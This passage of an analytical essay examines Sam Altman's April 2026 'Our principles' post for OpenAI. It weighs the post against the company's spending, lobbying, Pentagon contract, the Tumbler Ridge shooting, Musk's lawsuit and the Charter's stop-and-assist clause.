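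Altman had described the supplier's side of this arrangement a month earlier, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment company BlackRock. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* quotes his prediction that intelligence will be a utility, like electricity or water, and that people will "buy it from us on a meter". A household can use mains electricity without having any control over the power station. In many countries, though, public authorities limit what an electricity company can charge and require it to serve everyone in its area. An AI utility under similar rules would come close to what the democratization principle promises, but Altman does not offer in the post to accept them.

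A developer gives up more control when it releases a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model without permission. Wheatley (2026) points out in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that OpenAI released the weights of two models in 2025 but kept its most powerful models closed. Anthropic had released no model weights. Keeping models closed doesn't prove a commercial motive, since a developer cannot recall weights that turn out to be dangerous, but it did mean that OpenAI kept control of its strongest systems while offering access to them.

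In a February 2025 essay, Altman suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" so that the benefits of AGI would be widely shared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). People with a right to a fixed amount of computing power would depend less on a supplier's prices, though they would still depend on whoever ran the machines. In the April 2026 post, Altman wants to give everyone AI systems "with a lot of compute power" but no longer mentions a budget.

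Aisha Ali, who specialises in data governance, is one of the few named critics to apply this distinction to the prosperity principle. In *OpenAI's AGI Democracy Trap* (2026), she argues that whoever has the computing power will control AI and that everyone else "will rent access". She would give the public a say over training data and deployment, and let communities refuse a system altogether. Her proposals give "democratic" a more specific meaning than Altman does, although it is hard to imagine how the public would vote on the training data for a product used worldwide.

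Ali's article is unreliable on details. She puts quotation marks around sentences Altman did not write, in one case changing his "we need to" to "we will". She also gets the old Microsoft clause backwards, claiming that AGI would have given Microsoft exclusive access to OpenAI's models, when it would have ended Microsoft's rights. These errors don't affect her point about renting, which depends only on how OpenAI sells its models.

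### The spending that looks weird

Altman himself links the business to the mission. His list of things that "look weird" includes the data centres, the large purchases of computing power on "relatively small" revenue, and vertical integration, which means that a company runs several stages of production itself, in this case anything from data centres to the finished app. He says these are "driven by our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity".

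Altman's argument that shared prosperity needs cheap and plentiful computing power assumes that if computing power is scarce, suppliers have to ration it and the richest customers will probably get most of it. He doesn't say this in the post, but he had made the point earlier at the BlackRock conference. The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) reports that he warned there that only the rich would have AI if there wasn't enough to go around.

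He had also made the case at more length in September 2025, in an essay called "Abundant Intelligence". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025), a blog post, quotes his example. With ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on Earth, and a shortage would force a choice between the two. He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

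A shortage of capacity would probably force OpenAI to weigh cancer research and tutoring against advertising and office software, not only against each other, and what customers were willing to pay would influence the result. Extra capacity should make every use cheaper, but it does not ensure that the capacity goes to the uses that do people the most good.

The argument also supports building more computing power, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should be the one to buy it. If Google or a group of universities built the same data centres, the supply would be just as large, and for now every chip that OpenAI reserves is one that nobody else can have. Altman doesn't say so, but OpenAI could plausibly argue that large advance orders encourage chipmakers and power companies to expand, which eventually lowers costs for everyone.

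Vertical integration fits the argument least well. Altman says that it lowers costs and makes OpenAI's technology easier to use, and it may do both. But it can also make leaving harder for customers, and OpenAI could keep the savings instead of cutting its prices. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was more flexible about it in *Building abundant intelligence* (31 July 2026), where she wrote that the company could own, partner or buy, depending on what served the customer and made economic sense.

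heise credited Altman with a fuller defence than he wrote. In its account, he suggests that huge data centres, high energy consumption and investments of many billions may seem to contradict a decentralised future, but are necessary for making powerful AI widely available. Altman doesn't mention energy in the post and doesn't concede any contradiction with decentralisation. heise's version is better than the original, because it faces the difficulty that OpenAI wants to spread power by means of enormous, centralised industrial projects.

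### OpenAI's finances that week

On Monday 27 April, the day after Altman published the post, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets. According to Bloomberg's summary, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), ChatGPT had missed OpenAI's goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and the company had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 as Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers.

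The *Journal* also reported that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. According to Quartz (2026), board members had examined the data-centre agreements more closely and questioned Altman's drive for more computing power while growth was slowing.

The figures below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*, The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*, and Estrada's (2026) *Fortune* newsletter, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*.

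| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | About $13 billion, with losses of $8 billion | The Decoder |
| Yearly revenue at the rate of April 2026 | About $25 billion | The Next Web |
| Revenue target for 2026 | $30 billion | The Decoder |
| Cash OpenAI expected to use up in 2026 | $25 billion | The Decoder |
| Planned computing spending to 2030 | About $600 billion, down from $1.4 trillion | The Next Web |
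| Projected revenue in 2030 | More than $280 billion | Estrada |
| Funding round announced in March 2026 | $122 billion, valuing OpenAI at $852 billion | Estrada |

Altman's phrase "relatively small" was accurate. At $25 billion a year, $600 billion is 24 years of revenue. To reach $280 billion by 2030, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 83 per cent a year for four years. The $122 billion would not cover the difference for long. According to the *Journal*, OpenAI could spend it all within three years even if it met its revenue targets, and investors had attached conditions to part of it.

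OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait" and said the company was "firing on all cylinders". In a joint statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*, Altman and Friar called the report ridiculous and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". The Next Web correctly objected that none of this rebutted the specific claims. OpenAI did have good figures, such as 900 million weekly users in February, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but a company can grow very fast and still miss the targets on which it has based its spending.

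Investors sold shares in OpenAI's partners the next day. Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, fell 7.7 per cent, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell almost 10 per cent. Dan Ives of the financial firm Wedbush Securities told Estrada that this was an overreaction and that OpenAI was "strongly positioned". Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, reports a similar defence from Munster, whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI. Munster thought revenue was probably doubling every year, which would be more than fast enough to reach the 2030 projection.

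Munster also said that OpenAI's computing contracts depend on its growth rate. If so, the company can buy less when growth slows, and the commitments are less reckless than they look. The Next Web took the opposite view, that the spending was contractual and the revenue was only hoped for. The cut from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion shows that OpenAI can reduce its plans, but signed contracts are harder to reduce, and neither article explains the contracts' terms.

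All this gave OpenAI a motive to present its spending as part of a moral project, since it needed the support of investors, staff and governments. That motive does not show that Altman was insincere. The spending worried the finance chief and was not the safest way to make money, but the risk is not evidence of altruism either, because technology companies often accept large losses to win a market.

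The analysts' defence may be more telling, because Ives and Munster argued that demand was strong and the products were good without appealing to universal prosperity. If the data centres make sense to investors on those grounds alone, Altman's claim that a belief in prosperity drives their construction is at best incomplete.

In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) called the company's spending "pharaonic" and wrote that the nonprofit board members were pressing harder for returns to investors. She thought they might nudge Altman towards restraint. By Altman's argument, building less would delay prosperity, so investors' interests would then conflict with the principle.

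### Political spending

The Decoder was also sceptical about democratic decisions on AI at a time when "AI labs are funneling millions into lobbying through Super PACs". A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Lobbying officials directly is a separate activity, on which AI companies spend much less. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) puts OpenAI's federal lobbying at $1 million in the first three months of 2026 and Anthropic's at $1.6 million. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate that major AI players had put almost $200 million into super PAC operations for the 2026 midterm elections.

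The largest of these operations, Leading the Future, favours rapid AI development and light regulation. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by mid-April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency and has ties to three super PACs. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website, the gift may only be used to educate the public about AI policy.

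OpenAI says it gives no money to super PACs. In February its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told staff this in a memo and explained to CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. But Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Brockman and several of OpenAI's top investors had together given more than $100 million to Leading the Future. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, repeated the denial and described Brockman's support as personal.

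The separation may be less complete than that. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane advised on setting up the super PAC, and that Nathan Leamer, the head of an affiliated group, said in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leamer later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that the company paid anything. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's. That would reconcile the two accounts, but it would also mean that someone inside the operation saw little difference between the two sources of money.

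The evidence shows that OpenAI's president and investors made large political donations. The claim that OpenAI itself funds super PACs is an inference based mainly on Leamer's messages.

OpenAI's record on legislation is a better test of the democratization principle. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reviewed that record in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* about two weeks before the post. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI, and had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It was backing an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Newton accepted that OpenAI was to some extent working within the democratic process, but thought that its actions in Illinois amounted to a company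 writing rules to limit its own accountability.

Companies are entitled to argue against laws they think are bad. But a promise that laboratories will not decide alone is worth less if one of them works to weaken what others decide. OpenAI later improved its record. Transformer reports that the company dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill after employees complained, and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315.

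### The possible jab at Anthropic

The Decoder thought the democratization principle read like an indirect jab at Anthropic, whose limits on military use of its models had annoyed the Pentagon. On this reading, Altman's objection to decisions by "AI labs" was aimed at a rival that had restricted how an elected government could use its models. Altman doesn't name Anthropic in the post.

Other remarks from that month make some kind of jab quite likely. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of companies because of the danger it posed to computer security. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes Altman as saying that some people have long wanted AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people". In a staff memo reported by Platformer, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had more bluntly accused Anthropic of trading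 on fear and of wanting "a small group of elites" to control AI. Altman's post warns against consolidating power "in the hands of the few".

These remarks fit Mythos better than the Pentagon dispute, since they are about who may use AI. They don't prove that Altman wrote the principle with Anthropic in mind, and OpenAI had already opposed concentrated power in 2018, before Anthropic existed. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, rejected Dresser's description of Anthropic and said that such caricatures encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. If the principle was a jab at Anthropic, his complaint has some force against it too, because Altman says in the same post that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with other AGI efforts.

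### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

The best reply to The Decoder is that a business plan can serve a mission. A company that wants to bring AI to billions of people needs data centres and a way to pay for them. In July Friar openly linked the mission to the business, calling abundance part of OpenAI's mission and of "the economic engine that drives our business". Altman said OpenAI buys computing power for the sake of shared prosperity, and outsiders can hold him to that by checking whether prices fall and access spreads to people who could not otherwise afford it.

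Few named people seem to have discussed the passage itself, for or against. Ives and Munster were defending an investment, Friar works for OpenAI, and Ali is a careless critic. The argument therefore has to be settled largely by OpenAI's behaviour, which is difficult because the company would do many of the same things whether it was sincere or purely commercial.

In Altman's favour, he was writing about sharing out computing power at least fourteen months before the post, so he did not invent the idea to answer one bad week in the press. His earlier writing shows that he held this view, but not that it determined how much computing power OpenAI bought. The goal of universal prosperity also does little to explain why the figure fell from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, while a lower forecast of what OpenAI could afford would easily explain it.

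Falling prices are weaker evidence for Altman's argument than they appear. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent. Such cuts would be expected if Altman is right, but also from a company facing cheap open-weight competitors. A better test would be whether OpenAI keeps capacity for free users during a shortage, when business customers would pay more for it. Friar's article promises to measure how widely the benefits "can be shared", but its only measures of this are total numbers of users and businesses. Figures on use by income or country would help.

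In an October interview, Altman said that the mission would come first when the two motives conflict, and that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He also confirmed that he owns no direct equity in the company, which makes personal enrichment an unlikely motive. Asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". That answer is more relevant than his lack of equity to The Decoder's charge, which was about who controls the supply of AI.

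The most convincing evidence would be a sacrifice that OpenAI could have avoided. It has already suggested one. Fortune (2026) reported that, three weeks before the post, the company published policy proposals for sharing the benefits of AI, including higher taxes on capital gains, which its own shareholders would have to pay. If OpenAI lobbied for these taxes as hard as it lobbied against SB 1047, it would be much easier to believe that universal prosperity drives its decisions.

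## The trial, the company's record and the timing of the post

Many readers judged Altman's post more by its date and OpenAI's behaviour than by its wording. This was reasonable, because the principles leave the company a lot of discretion, and its record is the best available evidence of how it will use that discretion. The post came at an awkward time for Altman. In the previous two months, OpenAI had signed a disputed contract with the Pentagon, *The New Yorker* had questioned his honesty at length, and he had apologised to a Canadian town for a failure that preceded a mass shooting. The day after the post, a court in Oakland began choosing a jury for Elon Musk's lawsuit against him.

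| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | A shooter kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia |
| 27 February | OpenAI agrees to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work |
| 2 March | OpenAI announces extra contract wording on surveillance |
| 6 April | *The New Yorker*'s investigation of Altman makes news |
| 23 April | Altman dates his letter of apology to Tumbler Ridge, which becomes public the next day |
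| 26 April | Altman publishes "Our principles" |
| 27 April | Jury selection begins in Musk's suit |
| 18 May | The jury finds that Musk sued too late |

### The Pentagon agreement

In February, Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted access to its AI for military use, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude. Desmarais cited this episode as an example of the competition between the two companies in her comparison of the principles with the Charter.

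OpenAI reached its deal with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) on 27 February, a day earlier than Desmarais reports. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on the 28th, the company says it reached the agreement "yesterday". The confusion may come from time zones, since Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) appeared at 3:12 a.m. UTC on 28 February, still the evening of the 27th in America.

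Altman announced on X that the contract contained two of OpenAI's "most important safety principles": a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public would have to take this on trust and should not "expect any proof".

The contract excerpts OpenAI published are weaker than its summary of them. The company says one of its red lines is that its technology may not be used to direct autonomous weapons. The contract forbids this only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Pentagon policy allowed a weapon to operate without human control, that clause alone would not stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct it.

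OpenAI has two replies. It says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. In the published excerpts, though, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date identifying which version applies. OpenAI also says that it supplies the models only through the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. The cloud-only restriction is probably the better protection, since it doesn't depend on how a government lawyer reads the clause.

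On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. These limits are more than a public promise, because they are contract terms and OpenAI could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke them. But The Intercept's complaint is still partly justified, because OpenAI says it can check whether the Pentagon is respecting the red lines, but nobody outside the two organisations can.

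The Decoder thought the April 2026 principles were probably an indirect response to criticism of this deal. The wording gives this some support. OpenAI had defended the agreement by saying that it believed strongly in democracy and that AI developers had to collaborate closely with "the democratic process". Altman makes a similar point under democratization, writing that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone.

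But Altman's omissions count against this reading. Neither of the two "most important safety principles" he named in February is among the five he published eight weeks later, and he doesn't mention surveillance, weapons or the military in the post. If he had been answering critics of a military contract, he would probably have repeated those limits. Perhaps he thought them too specific for a general statement, although he did mention pathogens and open-source software.

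### eWeek's three tests

Harvey, writing for the technology site eWeek the day after the post, was more systematic than most. He read the principles as a claim that OpenAI should answer to the public as well as to its investors, and tested that claim against OpenAI's formal safety systems, internal culture and accountability after harm.

Harvey thought OpenAI did well on formal systems, based on its Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to judge whether a model's abilities have become dangerous. The framework deals with self-improving AI and cyberattacks as well as chemical and biological dangers. Harvey called it "detailed, serious work" and just the kind of infrastructure that the resilience principle describes. (He dates the latest update to two weeks before the post, but it may be a year older.) He assessed the written procedure, not how OpenAI had applied it to any particular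 model.

Harvey relied for his account of internal culture on Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation in *The New Yorker*, which he says drew on internal memos, personnel documents and more than 100 interviews with current and former employees. The title of the 16,000-word article is a question about whether Altman can be trusted. In the podcast interview *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss how Altman has sold OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors and the public.

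Harvey picked out three findings. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had compiled 70 pages of Slack messages that he said showed Altman misleading the board about safety procedures. OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" team 20 per cent of its computing power for research on controlling superintelligence, but the team reportedly received far less. OpenAI dissolved the team before it finished its work. When the reporters asked to speak to someone working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, a spokesperson said he was not familiar with the term.

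The messages are serious evidence, but they give only one side's account. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, had also compiled memos, and quotes the New Yorker's description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both men later founded companies that compete with OpenAI. That gives them a reason to think badly of Altman now, but they compiled the memos while they still worked for him, so commercial rivalry doesn't explain them.

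OpenAI's promise about computing power is easy to confirm. Shapira's 2023 opinion column, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, recorded the 20 per cent figure in the month OpenAI announced it, along with the team's goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. Those four years had not run out when Altman published the principles. The claim that the team got much less than promised rests on the New Yorker's reporting.

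The spokesperson's remark is the weakest of the three findings. Press officers do not do safety research, and OpenAI usually uses other terms for this work, such as "alignment" and "preparedness". Harvey was also cautious about the remark, using it only to raise the worry that OpenAI would find it harder to answer to outsiders if its own staff had stopped talking about such risks.

Harvey cited the Tumbler Ridge shooting when discussing accountability after harm. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activity in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police* (2026) reports that the company contacted police only after the shooting. OpenAI then found a second account linked to the shooter, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply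 sorry" the company had not alerted law enforcement.

Harvey places the apology one day before the principles, but the gap was slightly longer. Reuters' *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police* (2026), published on 25 April, gives the letter's date as 23 April, and Global News reported the apology on the 24th. The difference doesn't affect Harvey's argument that OpenAI promised to work with governments against serious harm just after admitting that it had not shared a warning.

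OpenAI said the account had not met its criteria for a report to the police. Some threshold is necessary, because with 900 million weekly users, reporting even one in a million each week would mean 900 reports a week, many of them probably about people writing fiction or venting anger. But OpenAI had already decided that this user was dangerous enough to ban, and the second account shows that the ban did not work. Telling the police about someone it had already singled out in this way would have added little to the company's workload, though it could have had serious consequences for an innocent user.

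The principles don't settle where the threshold for reporting users should be. Someone who wanted OpenAI to report more users could quote Altman's promise to err on the side of caution, and someone worried about surveillance of private conversations could quote his promise of autonomy for users. Harvey accepted that this was the test the principles were "least equipped to address retroactively", since OpenAI made its decision about the account ten months before Altman published them.

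The dispute has since moved to the courts. The New York Times (2026) reported on 4 September that survivors had filed 30 new lawsuits that week, after victims' families filed seven in April. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account. A judgment in one of these cases could set a far more precise rule than the principles do for when OpenAI has to report a user.

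Despite all this, Harvey thought the post was useful, mainly because it gave regulators, users and others "something concrete to measure future decisions against". He left open whether OpenAI was the right institution to enforce a standard it had written itself. His qualified defence of the post is quite a good one, because a company that publishes its aims, even for selfish reasons, gives critics something to quote when it falls short.

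But Harvey overstated how concrete the standard is. His best example is OpenAI's promise to the superalignment team, which reporters could check because it included a figure. None of the five principles contains a figure or a deadline. If Altman had promised in April to spend a fixed share of computing power on safety, or to publish the criteria for reporting users to the police, Harvey's second and third tests would be much easier to repeat in a year.

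### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) lists the two claims that went to trial. One was breach of charitable trust, which roughly means diverting money or property from the charitable purpose it was given for. The other was unjust enrichment, or keeping a benefit one has no fair right to. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

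Musk asked the court to unwind the for-profit business, remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* gives the sum as $134 billion. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, split the case into two phases. A jury would first consider whether the defendants were liable, and she would then decide on any remedies, but the case never reached the second phase.

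Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as one over whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. Testifying on 12 May, Altman denied trying to "steal a charity" and said that only a for-profit structure could have raised the money OpenAI needed. The legal question was narrower than the one Axios posed, and Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that the existential risk from AI was outside the scope of the trial.

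On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk had three years to bring his claims, and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The jury's role was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted its verdict the same day.

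OpenAI won, but the jury left Musk's accusation undecided, so the verdict neither shows that OpenAI had been faithful to its mission nor makes the accusation more credible. Musk treated the result as a technicality. According to The Decoder (2026), he announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The appeal may be hard to win, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and Fortune (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one.

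In March 2027, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear another case that Musk's companies have brought against OpenAI, this one about competition rather than the nonprofit mission. According to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, the companies accuse Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the AI chatbot market. Apple settled in September on undisclosed terms.

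There is no clear sign that either side relied on the Charter or the principles in the Oakland trial. The principles came too late to be of much use, because the dispute was about what OpenAI's founders had promised and done years earlier. The Charter might have been more relevant. OpenAI published it two months after Musk left the board, but he kept donating until 2020, so it could have helped show what OpenAI was telling donors when he made his later gifts.

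The Mendocino Voice (2026) wrote that Musk accused his fellow founders of betraying the company's "charitable charter", apparently meaning the nonprofit purpose they founded it for. A reader who had just seen a dozen articles about the 2018 Charter could easily think that Musk was suing to enforce it, so its promises must be legally binding.

The verdict did not change the Charter's legal status, because neither claim was for breach of the Charter. Musk had also alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, the kind of obligation that the Charter says OpenAI owes to humanity, but Gonzalez Rogers removed that claim from the case in May 2025. The Charter is still most likely to have legal force through the restructuring agreements, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware could try to enforce. An ordinary user who thinks OpenAI has broken the stop-and-assist clause has no obvious way to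 sue over it.

### What the timing can show

Altman may have published the principles to improve OpenAI's image before the trial. OpenAI knew the trial was coming. Law360 reported on 16 January that the judge had refused to decide Musk's fraud claims without a trial and had sent the case to an April trial. The company could have released a general statement of principles in March or June, but it chose a Sunday, the day before jury selection.

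A statement about benefiting humanity might also have been useful to OpenAI that weekend, because Musk's central accusation was that the company had abandoned this purpose, and reporters were about to spend three weeks repeating it. According to The Ringer (2026), Musk approached OpenAI's founders about a settlement two days before the trial. When Brockman turned him down, Musk threatened to make him and Altman "the most hated men in America". This exchange took place on 25 or 26 April, depending on whether "the trial" means jury selection or the opening statements. It probably did not prompt the post, which presumably took longer to write, but it shows the kind of publicity OpenAI could expect.

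The coincidence is less striking in context, though, because almost any date that spring would have looked suspicious. A post on Sunday 5 April would have come the day before the *New Yorker* investigation made news, and a week later it would have seemed like a response. A post in early May would have come in the middle of the trial. The actual date also fits several theories, since the post came three days after the date on the Tumbler Ridge letter and a day before the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on OpenAI's missed targets. These theories can't all be the main explanation, and the date alone isn't enough to choose between them.

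The post's content is only modestly helpful in explaining its timing. Altman doesn't mention Musk, the trial, the nonprofit's history, the Pentagon or Tumbler Ridge. The post would be a strange legal strategy, because the jurors were to decide whether OpenAI had broken its word in the past, and a new list of intentions was not evidence about that. It also carried risks, since Musk's lawyers could have quoted Altman's line that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". It seems more plausible that the post was meant to influence the press, investors or OpenAI's own staff than the jury.

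Altman had made a case similar to the principles in his "ring of power" blog post earlier in April, and OpenAI was already appealing to democracy in February. OpenAI also kept using the principles after it won the trial, and put them at the top of its public policy agenda on 3 June, 16 days after the verdict. The trial was therefore probably not the only reason for writing them, but it could still have been the reason for publishing them on that particular Sunday.

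Better evidence of motive would have to come from inside OpenAI, such as drafts, emails or testimony about when Altman started writing and who chose the date. The Musk litigation made public excerpts from Brockman's personal journal, as Law360 notes, but no comparable record of how the principles came about has emerged.

Altman doesn't explain the date in the post, though doing so could have spared OpenAI much of the speculation. He comes closest near the end, where he says "we are heading into a very impactful phase" as the technology improves, but that would have been equally true in March or June. This is a poor start for a document in which he promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's operating principles change.

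## The dropped promises and what safety commentators and former employees said

Altman promised to explain changes to OpenAI's principles, but he did not explain why his post omits the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, the change that bothered critics most. Under that clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and help it instead. Many readers saw the omission as the plainest example of OpenAI replacing a firm promise with a flexible one. But the promise was less firm than it looked, and at least one senior person at OpenAI thought the company had betrayed it as early as 2019.

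### Why the clause mattered

A race to AGI could be dangerous even if every company in it were fairly careful. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its closest rival and wants to spend six months testing a powerful new system. If it takes all six, it will lose its lead, perhaps to a company that tests less. So it may test for only three months, and the rival, expecting this, will hurry too. If the rival has promised to stop and help, the leader can take all six months and use the rival's researchers and computers for the testing.

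This only works if the leader believes the promise. Near the end of a race, a company would have strong reasons to keep going, since its investors could lose a fortune if it stopped and its staff would probably think they were the responsible ones. OpenAI made its promise in 2018, when it was a nonprofit lab and had much less to lose by standing aside. Committing early makes sense for this reason, but it also means nobody knows whether the commitment will hold until keeping it requires a large sacrifice.

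OpenAI used the clause to reassure people. Its February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause and the cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome". The cap was meant to keep OpenAI from being tempted to release something catastrophic in pursuit of unlimited profit. OpenAI has since given up the cap, so of the two safeguards only the clause is left.

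In April 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain (2025) published an open letter against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, signed by lawyers, economists, AI researchers and ten former OpenAI employees. The letter listed the clause among six safeguards that the plan put at risk. The signatories expected OpenAI to argue that it needed to restructure so that America could reach AGI before China. Citing the clause, they replied that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier, so it could offer its computing power, staff and technology to another one or to the government. This is a good reply if two laboratories would make more progress together than apart, which isn't certain.

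### Who would decide

OpenAI promised to help only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, and OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI thought the other leading companies were not aligned with its mission, and if so, why. The question is awkward because Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded after falling out with Altman, is an obvious candidate. If OpenAI called Anthropic careful, the clause would be closer to applying. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer was instead telling staff that Anthropic traded on fear.

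The Charter's odds are also hard to apply. Its example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, apparently for a single project. If three rivals each had an independent 30 per cent chance, there would be about a 66 per cent chance that at least one would succeed, but none would meet the condition. In practice the chances would not be independent, but no single project is likely to stand out in a crowded race, which is the most dangerous kind. OpenAI could still help one of the rivals, since the condition is only an example, but it could just as easily say that it was not yet time to help.

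The clause also applies only if the rival is close to building AGI "before we do". A company that believes it is ahead has no obligation under the clause, and companies tend to be optimistic about their own chances.

OpenAI was more precise about AGI when money depended on the definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft used to decide when Microsoft would lose its rights. Their 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a strange way to define intelligence, but it is measurable. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have had to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The stop-and-assist clause had no such panel. Judging whether a rival is close to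 AGI is harder than judging whether OpenAI has reached it, but outside experts could still have given an opinion that OpenAI would have had to answer.

Even the phrase "stop competing" is ambiguous. Euronews (2026) wrote that OpenAI had been committed to "putting a stop to its own models", which goes further than the Charter. OpenAI could plausibly stop training its most advanced systems while continuing to sell ChatGPT, and use the income to help the other project. Whether that would count as standing aside is one of the details OpenAI left to "case-by-case agreements".

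Outsiders could also do little if OpenAI ignored the clause. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees had to sign agreements putting the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". So an investor who lost money because OpenAI stood aside would have had trouble complaining. These agreements made it easier for OpenAI to keep its promise, but they didn't let rivals or the public enforce it.

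Not For Private Gain's signatories feared that a public benefit corporation without nonprofit control "could easily abandon" the Charter's commitments. OpenAI eventually kept the nonprofit in control, and Not For Private Gain's *November update* recorded that the clause had survived "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter". The update listed as a loss that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI itself once OpenAI had developed it.

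### Amodei's objection

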